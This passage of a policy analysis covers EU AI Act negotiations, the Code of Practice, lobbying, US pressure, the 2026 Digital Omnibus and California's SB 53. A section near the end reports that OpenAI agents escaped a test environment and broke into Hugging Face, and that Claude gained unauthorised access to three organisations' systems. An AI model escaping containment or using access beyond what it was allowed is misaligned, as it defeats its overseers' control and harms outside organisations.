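Parliament was united in wanting binding rules. Its members thought it unacceptable to exempt the most powerful models and leave the burden on smaller companies, as Bertuzzi (2024) reported for the news site Euractiv. But its negotiators had not ruled out a code of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Building on this, the Commission proposed a compromise in which codes would help companies comply with binding rules instead of replacing them. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reports that the negotiators provisionally settled on something close to this in a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December. They agreed on the rest of the law shortly before midnight on 8 December.

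The compromise has two tiers. Developers of any general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of free and open-source models have fewer duties. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against cyberattacks. These additional duties also apply to open-source models.

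A model falls into the upper tier by default if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in total. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (adjustable number) for every token (fragment of text) the model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 operations and stay below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations and put it in the upper tier. Genna notes that this is only a presumption and that the Commission can depart from it in either direction.

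Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023). A new AI Office inside the Commission oversees the most advanced models.

Observers disagreed about who had won. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach to foundation models had prevailed. Corporate Europe Observatory called the deal a major victory for the largest developers, because it dropped most of the duties that Parliament had proposed, including checks on fundamental rights. Both views are partly right, because Parliament got binding duties, which the three governments had tried to prevent, but the heavier ones applied to very few companies. Corporate Europe Observatory counted GPT-4 as the only model above the threshold in March 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called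 the final version "perfectly manageable".

The Council got more of what it wanted on policing. Parliament had wanted to ban real-time facial recognition and similar technology in public places, but the final text let police use it in certain cases, such as preventing terrorist attacks. These exceptions later helped win over part of the French government.

### How the member states came to approve it

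France, Germany and Italy were unenthusiastic about the deal. Genna explains that four member states can be enough to block a decision in the Council, so they needed at least one more. Blocking the deal would have sent the text back to the trilogues and put the whole law at risk. Mistral would have benefited if no agreement had been reached, because its models would have remained free of the new duties, but governments had to weigh that benefit against the risk of losing everything else in the law.

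Belgium took over the Council presidency in January 2024 and asked member states to accept or reject the text as it stood. According to Bertuzzi, France tried to delay the vote and gather enough opposition to win changes. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, shared some of France's objections, but his coalition partners did not, and he gave way in the last week before the vote. Italy had no leading AI start-up to defend. It also held the presidency of the G7, where AI was an important topic, and preferred to avoid a public dispute.

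The French government was divided too. The economy ministry criticized the deal, but the culture ministry wanted to protect copyright holders and the interior ministry was satisfied with the police exceptions. France had less leverage than in the farm talks with the United States, when the member states informally agreed to decide by consensus. Once Germany and Italy had dropped their opposition, France could no longer credibly threaten to block the text. All 27 ambassadors approved it on 2 February 2024, and Parliament followed on 13 March.

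Accounts differ on what France got for its vote. Foo wrote for Reuters that France had secured strict conditions on business secrets and administrative burdens. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* lists a promise to update the systemic-risk threshold regularly and a mention of business secrecy in one of the law's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles. But Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) concludes that France backed down on its two remaining objections, that the copyright transparency rule was too broad and that the threshold was too low. The text had hardly changed since December, so Open Future's reading seems closer to the truth. The economy ministry still announced that "we have been heard", which was useful to a minister who had to explain the vote to French companies.

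Domestic politics probably explain much of the difference in how long the three governments held to their original position, since the text and the voting rules were the same for all of them. Italy had no national champion and put up little resistance. Germany had one, but its coalition did not support the minister defending it. France had the best-connected start-up and held out longest. A simpler explanation, that the governments wanted to protect European industry and accepted the best terms they could get, accounts for their original position but not for the order in which they gave it up.

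### Who drafted the Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on how to evaluate a model or which systemic risks to look for, and leaves this to a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the law. Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the Commission appointed the drafters in September 2024. These thirteen independent experts led four working groups and published a first draft in November. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the next two drafts to 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025.

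The process was open to many people, but not on equal terms. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group, investigated it using interviews and leaked lobby papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that more than 1,000 people and organisations expressed interest and that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. Companies that train models had their own workshops with the working group chairs, and nearly half of the companies on the reported invitation list were American. Other participants submitted questions in advance and voted on which ones the AI Office should answer. They could not unmute themselves or post comments during meetings. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

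Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed developers, which was true by headcount. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission again gave a few leading American companies privileged access as drafting neared its end.

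The two campaign groups also complained to the European Ombudsman about the consultants supporting the AI Office. One of the consultancies, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. The consultants reportedly organised meetings and summarised written comments, which could have given them some influence over what the drafters read. But the groups did not show that the consultants changed the text, and Christoph Demmke, a professor the groups consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

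More importantly, the Commission now needed the consent of different parties. Parliament had no vote on the Code. The Commission and the AI Board, made up of member states' representatives, had to approve it, and developers could then decide whether to sign. One civil society participant said the Code would be "a joke" if developers refused, and that the drafters would therefore concede enough to get them to sign. The American government also objected to the Code and put pressure on the Commission. In February 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, promised that the Code would not add "any extra burden".

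### Changes to risk lists, outside evaluation and copyright

The second draft separated systemic risks, which developers had to assess, from additional risks, which they could choose to consider. It classed large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. Google and Microsoft asked the drafters, in identical wording, to make assessing it optional, and the third draft made the change. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the Act gives discrimination and loss of privacy as examples of systemic risks.

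People who had negotiated the Act also objected. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), Brando Benifei, Carme Artigas and six others wrote that making it voluntary to address risks to fundamental rights and democracy "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement". Benifei had led the negotiations for Parliament and Artigas for the Council, so negotiators from both sides were accusing the Code's drafters of rewriting what they had agreed. The signatories asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

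The legal disagreement is over the Act's definition of systemic risk. The Act describes such a risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and also as one that may harm fundamental rights. The third draft relied on the first part. Much weaker models can also discriminate, so on this reading discrimination is not specific to advanced ones. The letter's signatories, relying on the second part, argued that capabilities help determine which models fall into the upper tier, and that the developer of such a model must then assess all the systemic risks it poses.

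Developers did not get everything they asked for. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, proposed making harmful manipulation optional as well. The paper is probably Microsoft's, because its reference number contains the date on which Microsoft's German subsidiary updated its register entry, according to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025). But the published Code kept harmful manipulation among the four risks that developers must always assess, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control over a model, and cyberattacks. Developers must also consider whether a model poses other systemic risks, including to fundamental rights.

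Negotiations over outside evaluation followed a similar course. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry paper on the second draft, called mandatory third-party assessments a risk to intellectual property and a likely bottleneck. The third draft still included outside assessment before and after release. The paper probably written by Microsoft cited a recital of the Act that allows either internal or external testing, and asked the drafters to encourage outside assessment only when a model posed new risks, the developer lacked expertise and qualified assessors were available. The final Code requires independent outside evaluation but allows exceptions, for example when a developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Even with these exceptions, the requirement is much stronger than what the probable Microsoft paper proposed.

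Companies fought hardest over copyright. A participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" the resistance on copyright. The second draft would have required developers to carry out due diligence on datasets they obtained from others. The industry paper proposed "reasonable efforts" instead. The third draft required only reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information about the datasets. It also replaced a ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model with a promise to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. The change to "reasonable efforts" was the one industry had requested, but the phrase is too common in contracts to prove that the drafters copied it from the paper.

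The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act. Benifei said in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that developers had "obtained important concessions", but that members of Parliament had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. Parliament had no vote on the Code but seems to have had some influence on it, perhaps because the Commission would need Parliament's support to pass later laws.

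### Signing, signing in part and refusing

A developer that refused to sign the code of practice still had to obey the Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that it would have to demonstrate compliance through other means. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine would be €3 billion. If signing reduced the chance of that fine by one percentage point, it would save the company €30 million on average.

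Most leading Western developers signed the code in full. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. These companies sell models or computing services to European businesses. Many of those businesses must comply with the Act themselves and would probably prefer a supplier whose paperwork the Commission already accepts. Refusing could therefore have lost the developers customers and led to more dealings with the regulator. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Google signed despite warning of unintended consequences.

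Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said the other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright provisions an overreach. It must still meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties, but has to find its own way to prove compliance. By signing one chapter, xAI could use the Commission's approved method for the most technical duties without committing to copyright measures it disliked. This left it with less legal certainty on copyright, over which authors and publishers were already suing AI companies.

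Meta refused to sign any part of the code. It had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobby paper, and its top lobbyist had said it would not sign without significant changes. The drafters did make significant changes, so either the threat was partly a bargaining position or the changes were too small for Meta. Meta also had less to lose by refusing than the signatories did. It made most of its money from advertising and released its main models for others to download, so it had fewer business customers to reassure. It was also used to disputes with European regulators and may not have been very worried about another.

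These choices are weak evidence for two-level bargaining. Companies as different as IBM and Mistral in their owners, customers and staff accepted the same terms, and legal certainty would have been enough reason for each of them to do so. Customers may help explain why Meta behaved differently, but a company comparing the costs of two ways to comply would have made the same decision even if no customer had asked it to sign.

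### What the lobbying figures measure

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimate that the technology industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*). Meta was the largest spender at €10 million, followed by Microsoft and Apple at €7 million each. The groups' earlier totals were €97 million in 2021 and €113 million in 2023 (Agence Europe, 2025, *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*), so spending grew by more than half in four years.

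The groups added up what companies and associations declared in the EU's Transparency Register. Lobbyists may declare a range, and the groups counted the lowest value in each, according to *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*. This makes the total conservative if the declarations are honest. But Daniel Freund (2026), a Green member of the European Parliament, points out that registration is not legally mandatory and that there are no effective sanctions for bad data. The total covers every digital subject, including competition, privacy and online platforms. The groups report in MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) that AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025, but the register does not show how much companies spent on the Code.

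In June 2026 the same groups put technology lobbying at €73 million in LobbyControl's *Big business spends more on lobbying than ever* (2026). That figure covers only organisations that spend more than €1 million a year, so it does not show that spending has halved.

They also found that 78 per cent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with business. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023), published before the year ended, had put the share at 86 per cent. These counts show who had the chance to persuade officials, but not whether they succeeded.

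Spending was a poor guide to influence in these negotiations. Meta spent the most and still rejected the result. Mistral had only 22 employees, but it had the support of a government that could threaten to block the law, which for a short time probably gave it more influence than any lobbying budget could.

### The Brussels effect

The Council hoped the Act would become a global standard, as the EU's data protection law had. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. It can happen when other governments copy EU rules, or when companies apply them worldwide because one set of practices is cheaper to run than two.

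Chatham House, a British think tank, finds that the effect "has yet to materialize in AI". Many governments that might have copied the EU have avoided strict regulation or have prioritized their relations with the United States or China. This finding mostly concerns governments, and whether companies apply the EU's rules elsewhere depends partly on whether they can limit a practice to Europe.

Some duties are hard to confine to the EU. A developer usually trains a model once and sells it in many countries, so if a European evaluation leads it to retrain the model, customers everywhere get the safer version. It also cannot easily remove a copyrighted book from the model for European users alone. The industry paper on the second draft warned that the copyright provisions might apply outside the EU and asked the drafters to exclude such effects.

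Other duties concern only developers' dealings with the EU. Developers based elsewhere must appoint a representative in the EU, and they send safety reports and notices of serious incidents to the AI Office but not to American or Indian regulators. The summary of training data falls in between, because EU law requires developers to publish it but anyone in the world can read it.

It is hard to tell what developers changed because of the Code. Several of them already tested for dangerous capabilities under their own safety frameworks, so they may have come to run these tests on every model even without the Code. California passed its own law in September 2025, which makes later changes hard to attribute to the Code as well. The best evidence would be a practice that a developer started because of the Code and then applied in countries where no law required it. The Commission's list of signatories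 does not provide this evidence because it records only who promised to follow the Code. So far, the main argument for a Brussels effect on safety practices is that training separate models for Europe would be expensive.

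## American pressure on European AI rules, 2025–2026

The EU passed its AI Act before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, then had to phase it in while his administration attacked European technology rules. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's requirements. American pressure may have contributed, but European companies had also been complaining about the Act since 2023, and the technical standards they needed for compliance were late.

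### From the Paris speech to the trade talks

At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and called for a "deregulatory flavor" (Boston Global Forum, *Four Pillars Roundup*, 2025). He also criticised the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the EU's data protection law. The Associated Press (2025) called the speech a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks, and noted that more than 60 nations signed a joint statement but the United States did not.

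On the same day, the Commission adopted a work programme that dropped a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI. The Commission said it had dropped the law because it did not expect Parliament and the Council to agree on it. Officials must have prepared the programme before Vance spoke, although the decision looked like a concession to Washington.

American officials then turned to the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code as it then stood. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* reports that the letter called the Code "excessively burdensome". According to The Star's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), the letter also went to several European governments. Washington was therefore lobbying both the Commission and governments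 represented on the AI Board, whose approval the Code needed.

The letter cannot have caused the Code's best-known concessions, because it came after them. Fortune (2025) reported in March that lawmakers who had helped shape the Act feared the EU would water it down under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. By then the third draft had made it optional to assess the risk of discrimination, as Google and Microsoft had asked. The final Code still required outside evaluation, even after the letter. Washington's general hostility may have influenced the drafters before the letter, but the companies were asking for the same changes on their own behalf.

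An AI Office official said in May 2025 that American companies did not seem to have changed their attitude to the Code since Trump took office (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). The official had an obvious interest in saying so, but most leading American developers later signed it.

Tariffs were a more serious threat than letters. In February 2025 Trump told officials to consider them as a response to foreign digital taxes and regulations that he said targeted American companies. The EU and the United States reached a trade deal in July that set a 15 per cent tariff on most European exports to the United States. In a joint statement on 21 August they promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU's only specific promise on those barriers was not to charge network usage fees, which telecoms companies had wanted large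 online services to pay. The statement did not mention the AI Act.

Four days later Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules discriminated against American companies. In November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told European ministers that relief from steel and aluminium tariffs depended on changes to their digital rules. American lawmakers were still objecting to those rules in July 2026, according to *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). They wanted a Section 301 trade investigation into the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of large platforms, but did not include the AI Act in their request.

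The Commission maintained that its digital laws were not up for negotiation in the trade talks. It took this position partly on principle, but it also could not have amended the laws without the votes of Parliament and the Council, and some members of Parliament would have opposed a concession made under threat. European negotiators therefore had a truthful reason to refuse, much like the administration in Schelling's example, which bargains within limits set by Congress.

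### What Europeans wanted before the threats

European companies and governments were objecting to parts of the AI Act before Trump won the November 2024 election. In June 2023 more than 150 executives from companies including Airbus, Renault and Siemens signed an open letter saying that Parliament's version of the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed the rules for foundation models. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on competitiveness that the Commission's president had requested. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes the report as denouncing the Act as overly complex and restrictive and calling for its reform.

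These documents show that Europeans wanted lighter rules before Washington started making threats, but not that they already wanted to postpone the rules. The best-known demands for a delay came after the Paris speech. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in June 2025. On 3 July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the duties for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. The Commission replied the next day that there would be no pause.

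The problem with the standards predated the American pressure. The Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as an appropriate level of accuracy. Technical standards turn these requirements into procedures, and authorities presume that a company following them complies with the Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline and expected to continue into 2026. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, so companies would have had little or no time to apply the standards, regardless of who was US president.

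The Commission changed its position between July and 19 November 2025, when it proposed a delay. By then Draghi had called for a pause in the high-risk rules, the standards were still unfinished, and Trump had renewed his threats. Timing alone cannot show how much each of these influenced the Commission, so the content of the proposal is better evidence.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI is the EU's first set of amendments to the AI Act. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to start. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay in those duties to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

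| Duty | Previous date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in recruitment, education or policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
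| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Telling users that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | No change |

The amendments also loosened some rules permanently. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who use AI understand it sufficiently, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The amendments also removed machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules, and the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the law on machinery.

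The AI Office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems built on general-purpose models when the same corporate group developed both the system and the model. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it can carry out inspections, accept binding commitments and impose penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day an infringement continues.

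Parliament also won a new prohibition during the negotiations. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned "nudification" apps, which make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems designed for these purposes, as well as general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. The scandal over xAI's Grok chatbot had already made this problem widely known. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that the ban was not in the Commission's proposal.

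Parliament was in a good position to ask for the ban. If the talks had failed, the high-risk duties would have started on 2 August without the standards, which industry, the Commission and most governments wanted to avoid. Members who disliked deregulation could use that deadline to get something in return. The ban probably also made the package easier for them to support, which would make it a side-payment in Putnam's sense, although few politicians would have wanted to oppose such a ban anyway.

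Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic. In her view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the EU has only gained time. If she is right, the companies that asked for a pause got one, but not the simpler law many wanted.

### Threats, industry or late standards

The content of the Omnibus suggests that American threats did not cause the delay. The US Mission had objected to the Code, and Trump's tariff threats concerned platforms and digital taxes. The Omnibus kept the duties for general-purpose models, which mattered most to American developers, and strengthened the office that enforces them. The duties it postponed fall heavily on European manufacturers, banks, employers and public authorities.

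A weaker version of the American explanation is harder to dismiss. American pressure may have strengthened the Europeans who already wanted deregulation, as it strengthened supporters of economic stimulus in Germany before the Bonn summit. The duties for general-purpose models had already been in force for almost a year, and withdrawing an existing duty is more awkward than postponing a future one. American companies also sell high-risk systems and benefit from the delay. Supporting this explanation would require evidence that particular officials or governments changed their minds because of the threats, since the dates show only that the threats came before the proposal.

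Unfinished standards explain why the delay covered some duties and not others. Developers of general-purpose models could already use the Code of Practice, while companies with high-risk systems had no equivalent. But unfinished standards do not explain why the Omnibus set fixed dates. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties should start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were ready. Parliament and the Council rejected this. Unless the EU passes another delay, the duties will start in December 2027 or August 2028, whether the standards are finished early or are late again.

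European industry had reason to want those fixed dates, because companies can plan around them. It also had the most to gain from the change for machinery, where Europe has many large manufacturers. But companies including Mistral did not get the pause they had requested for general-purpose models.

Late standards and European lobbying most likely explain the delay to the high-risk duties. The late standards gave the Commission a practical reason to postpone, and companies had already persuaded several governments that the Act was too burdensome. American threats probably made a delay more attractive to officials worried about trade, but the EU would probably have postponed the duties without them to avoid enforcing rules that companies did not yet have the tools to follow.

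### Britain's postponed bill

Britain delayed its rules earlier and with less difficulty. Labour came to power in July 2024 promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and ministers hoped to publish a bill by the end of that year. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that they had delayed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration. By June they were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright and take at least another year.

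On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The government said the institute would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. Like the United States, Britain had also declined to sign the Paris statement, although it denied following the American lead.

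The timing suggests that ministers were considering American preferences, but they also had other motives. They wanted AI investment to help a weak economy, and a dispute over whether developers could train models on copyrighted work had made any AI bill harder to pass. The institute was already studying weapons and cyberattacks before it changed its name. Britain also made the change before the Trump administration renamed the American AI safety institute in June 2025, so it was not copying that decision, though it may have anticipated it.

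Britain and the EU also started from different legal positions. Britain had no law to amend, so ministers could delay by doing nothing, without needing a vote. In the EU, the Act's duties would start on schedule unless majorities in Parliament and the Council agreed to a delay, and those majorities could demand changes in return. Equal pressure from Washington would therefore have been more likely to produce a quick delay in London than in Brussels.

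### A model of regulation and evasion

Lancieri and colleagues describe regulation as a three-step game. A government first decides whether to regulate what companies do on its territory. Companies then comply, leave the market, or evade the rule by moving the activity to a country with lighter rules while still hoping to sell the product in the original country. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to activities abroad.

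Google Books shows how a company can evade a law by working outside its territory. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the "fair use" exception to copyright. Europeans could use the service, but European copyright law did not cover the copying because it had taken place abroad. Competition law shows how governments can respond. American and European authorities used to pursue only violations on their own territory, but as international cartels grew, they began to prosecute any cartel that raised prices at home, wherever its members had made their agreement.

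Suppose that complying with a testing rule would cost a developer €40 million a year, while moving the tests abroad would cost €10 million. The developer moves them. The government then applies its rule to every model sold on its market, wherever it was tested, and fines for ignoring the rule average €50 million a year. Evasion now costs €60 million, so the developer complies. If the government caught so few violations that the average fine was only €5 million a year, evasion would cost €15 million and would still be cheaper than complying. If the developer earned only €30 million a year in that market before these costs, strict enforcement would drive it out.

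The model has four possible results within one country: no regulation, compliance, a mix of compliance and evasion, or withdrawal. Competition between governments complicates it, because a country can attract companies by offering lighter rules, and companies can use that competition to obtain concessions elsewhere. In a shorter article for ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold cite Trump's January 2025 order withdrawing Biden-era AI safety measures as an example of a government moving its policy towards the interests of its own industry. They also say that Mistral partly captured regulators in the EU.

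From the beginning, the AI Act has covered providers anywhere in the world if their systems affect the EU market, so developers gain less by moving abroad. Some gaps remain. For example, it is unclear whether EU copyright law covers training done outside the EU. Apple and Meta have also withheld models from Europe, saying its regulation is unpredictable.

Lancieri and colleagues predict fragmented AI rules with occasional cooperation, rather than a Brussels effect or worldwide harmonisation, because governments see AI as too important to let another country regulate it for them. The American response to European rules fits this prediction. It also means that when the Commission enforces its rules against an American company, it may have to weigh the result against tariffs on European cars or steel. The paper's simplest game-theoretic model leaves out this trade-off because it assumes that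 a government considers only its own territory.

### The Commission and the escaped agents

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models. Its first major test came from incidents that summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reports that Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the environment, giving Claude real internet access when it should have been working in a simulation.

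Virkkunen, the digital commissioner, called a meeting of the Commission's scientific panel on 9 October. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office then followed the panel's advice and asked Anthropic and OpenAI about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, whether these had affected European organisations and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. It received their replies on 24 November.

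The main legal question is whether the Act applies to a model during testing. The Act exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disputed whether it applied in this case. A Commission official told journalists that the EU would not apply the rules to testing itself but would apply them if a model escaped and affected the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission can also cite Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as use.

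Both sides have a reasonable argument. If the exemption ended whenever a test went wrong, developers could not know in advance which tests the Act covered. But if it protected every test, a developer could let an unreleased model cause serious damage in Europe without breaking the Act, yet be fined for a less harmful failure by a model on sale. The companies' position would be weaker if the escaped models were versions they already sold in Europe.

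The Commission's interpretation resembles the change in competition law because it gives more weight to where the effects occur than to where the company acted. The incidents do not fit Lancieri and colleagues' definition of evasion, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies and there is no sign that they moved tests out of Europe to avoid the Act. A broad exemption could still encourage evasion later by giving developers a reason to keep risky work in the testing phase longer.

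On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Its position was the same on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission had imposed no fines.

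Neither report includes an American government response to the planned investigations. Bloomberg warns that the investigations could increase tensions with Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. In the trade talks, the Commission could resist such complaints by pointing to its legislature. That would be harder here, because the Commission can open or delay an investigation without a vote in Parliament or the Council. A delay until January would still be weak evidence that Washington influenced the decision, since officials received the companies' replies only in late November.

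## California, New York and the fight over federal preemption

The Trump administration was also trying to stop American states from regulating AI. Congress had passed no law on frontier safety, so California and New York wrote their own, and developers asked Congress for a single national law that would preempt the state laws. In both states, the legislature passed a strict bill, but the governor would accept only a weaker one.

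### California's two bills

State senator Scott Wiener, who later criticised Anthropic's draft federal law, wrote both of California's bills. The first, SB 1047, passed the State Assembly 49 to 15 in August 2024, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with its *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

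| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Release | Banned if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No restriction |
| Liability | Attorney general could seek damages, punitive damages, court orders and penalties | Attorney general can seek civil penalties |
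| Maximum penalty | For violations causing harm or an imminent threat, 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, then 30 per cent for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully before training starts | No requirement |
| Audit | Independent audit every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Published documents | Redacted safety protocol and audit report | Safety framework and a report on each new model |
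| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

SB 1047 would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and other critical harms. SB 53 instead makes them publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law lists the subjects the plan must cover but sets no minimum standard of safety, so a developer with a weak plan can comply by carrying it out. The developer can also weaken its plan later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. But it now risks a fine for breaking promises that used to be voluntary.

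SB 1047 would have allowed much larger penalties than SB 53does. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, a first serious violation of SB 1047 could have cost the developer $20 million and a second $60 million, not counting damages. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

The bills also define incidents differently. SB 1047 included the escape of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and a model acting without a user's request, if either demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. SB 53 separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test meant to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 caused no reported injuries, so OpenAI's duty to report it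 probably depended on whether it met the deception criteria.

The following month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve their security. By August 2026 OpenAI was already paying for such measures, so the new rules would have added less to its costs than to those of rivals that had not adopted them.

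### Why Newsom signed the second bill

Newsom (2024) objected that SB 1047 singled out models by cost and computing power instead of by how people used them. He also wanted a law based on evidence about what AI systems could do. SB 53 addressed only the second concern. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and adds a revenue threshold, which is even less related to how people use a model. The main change was to developers' obligations, which probably mattered more to Newsom than his veto message suggests.

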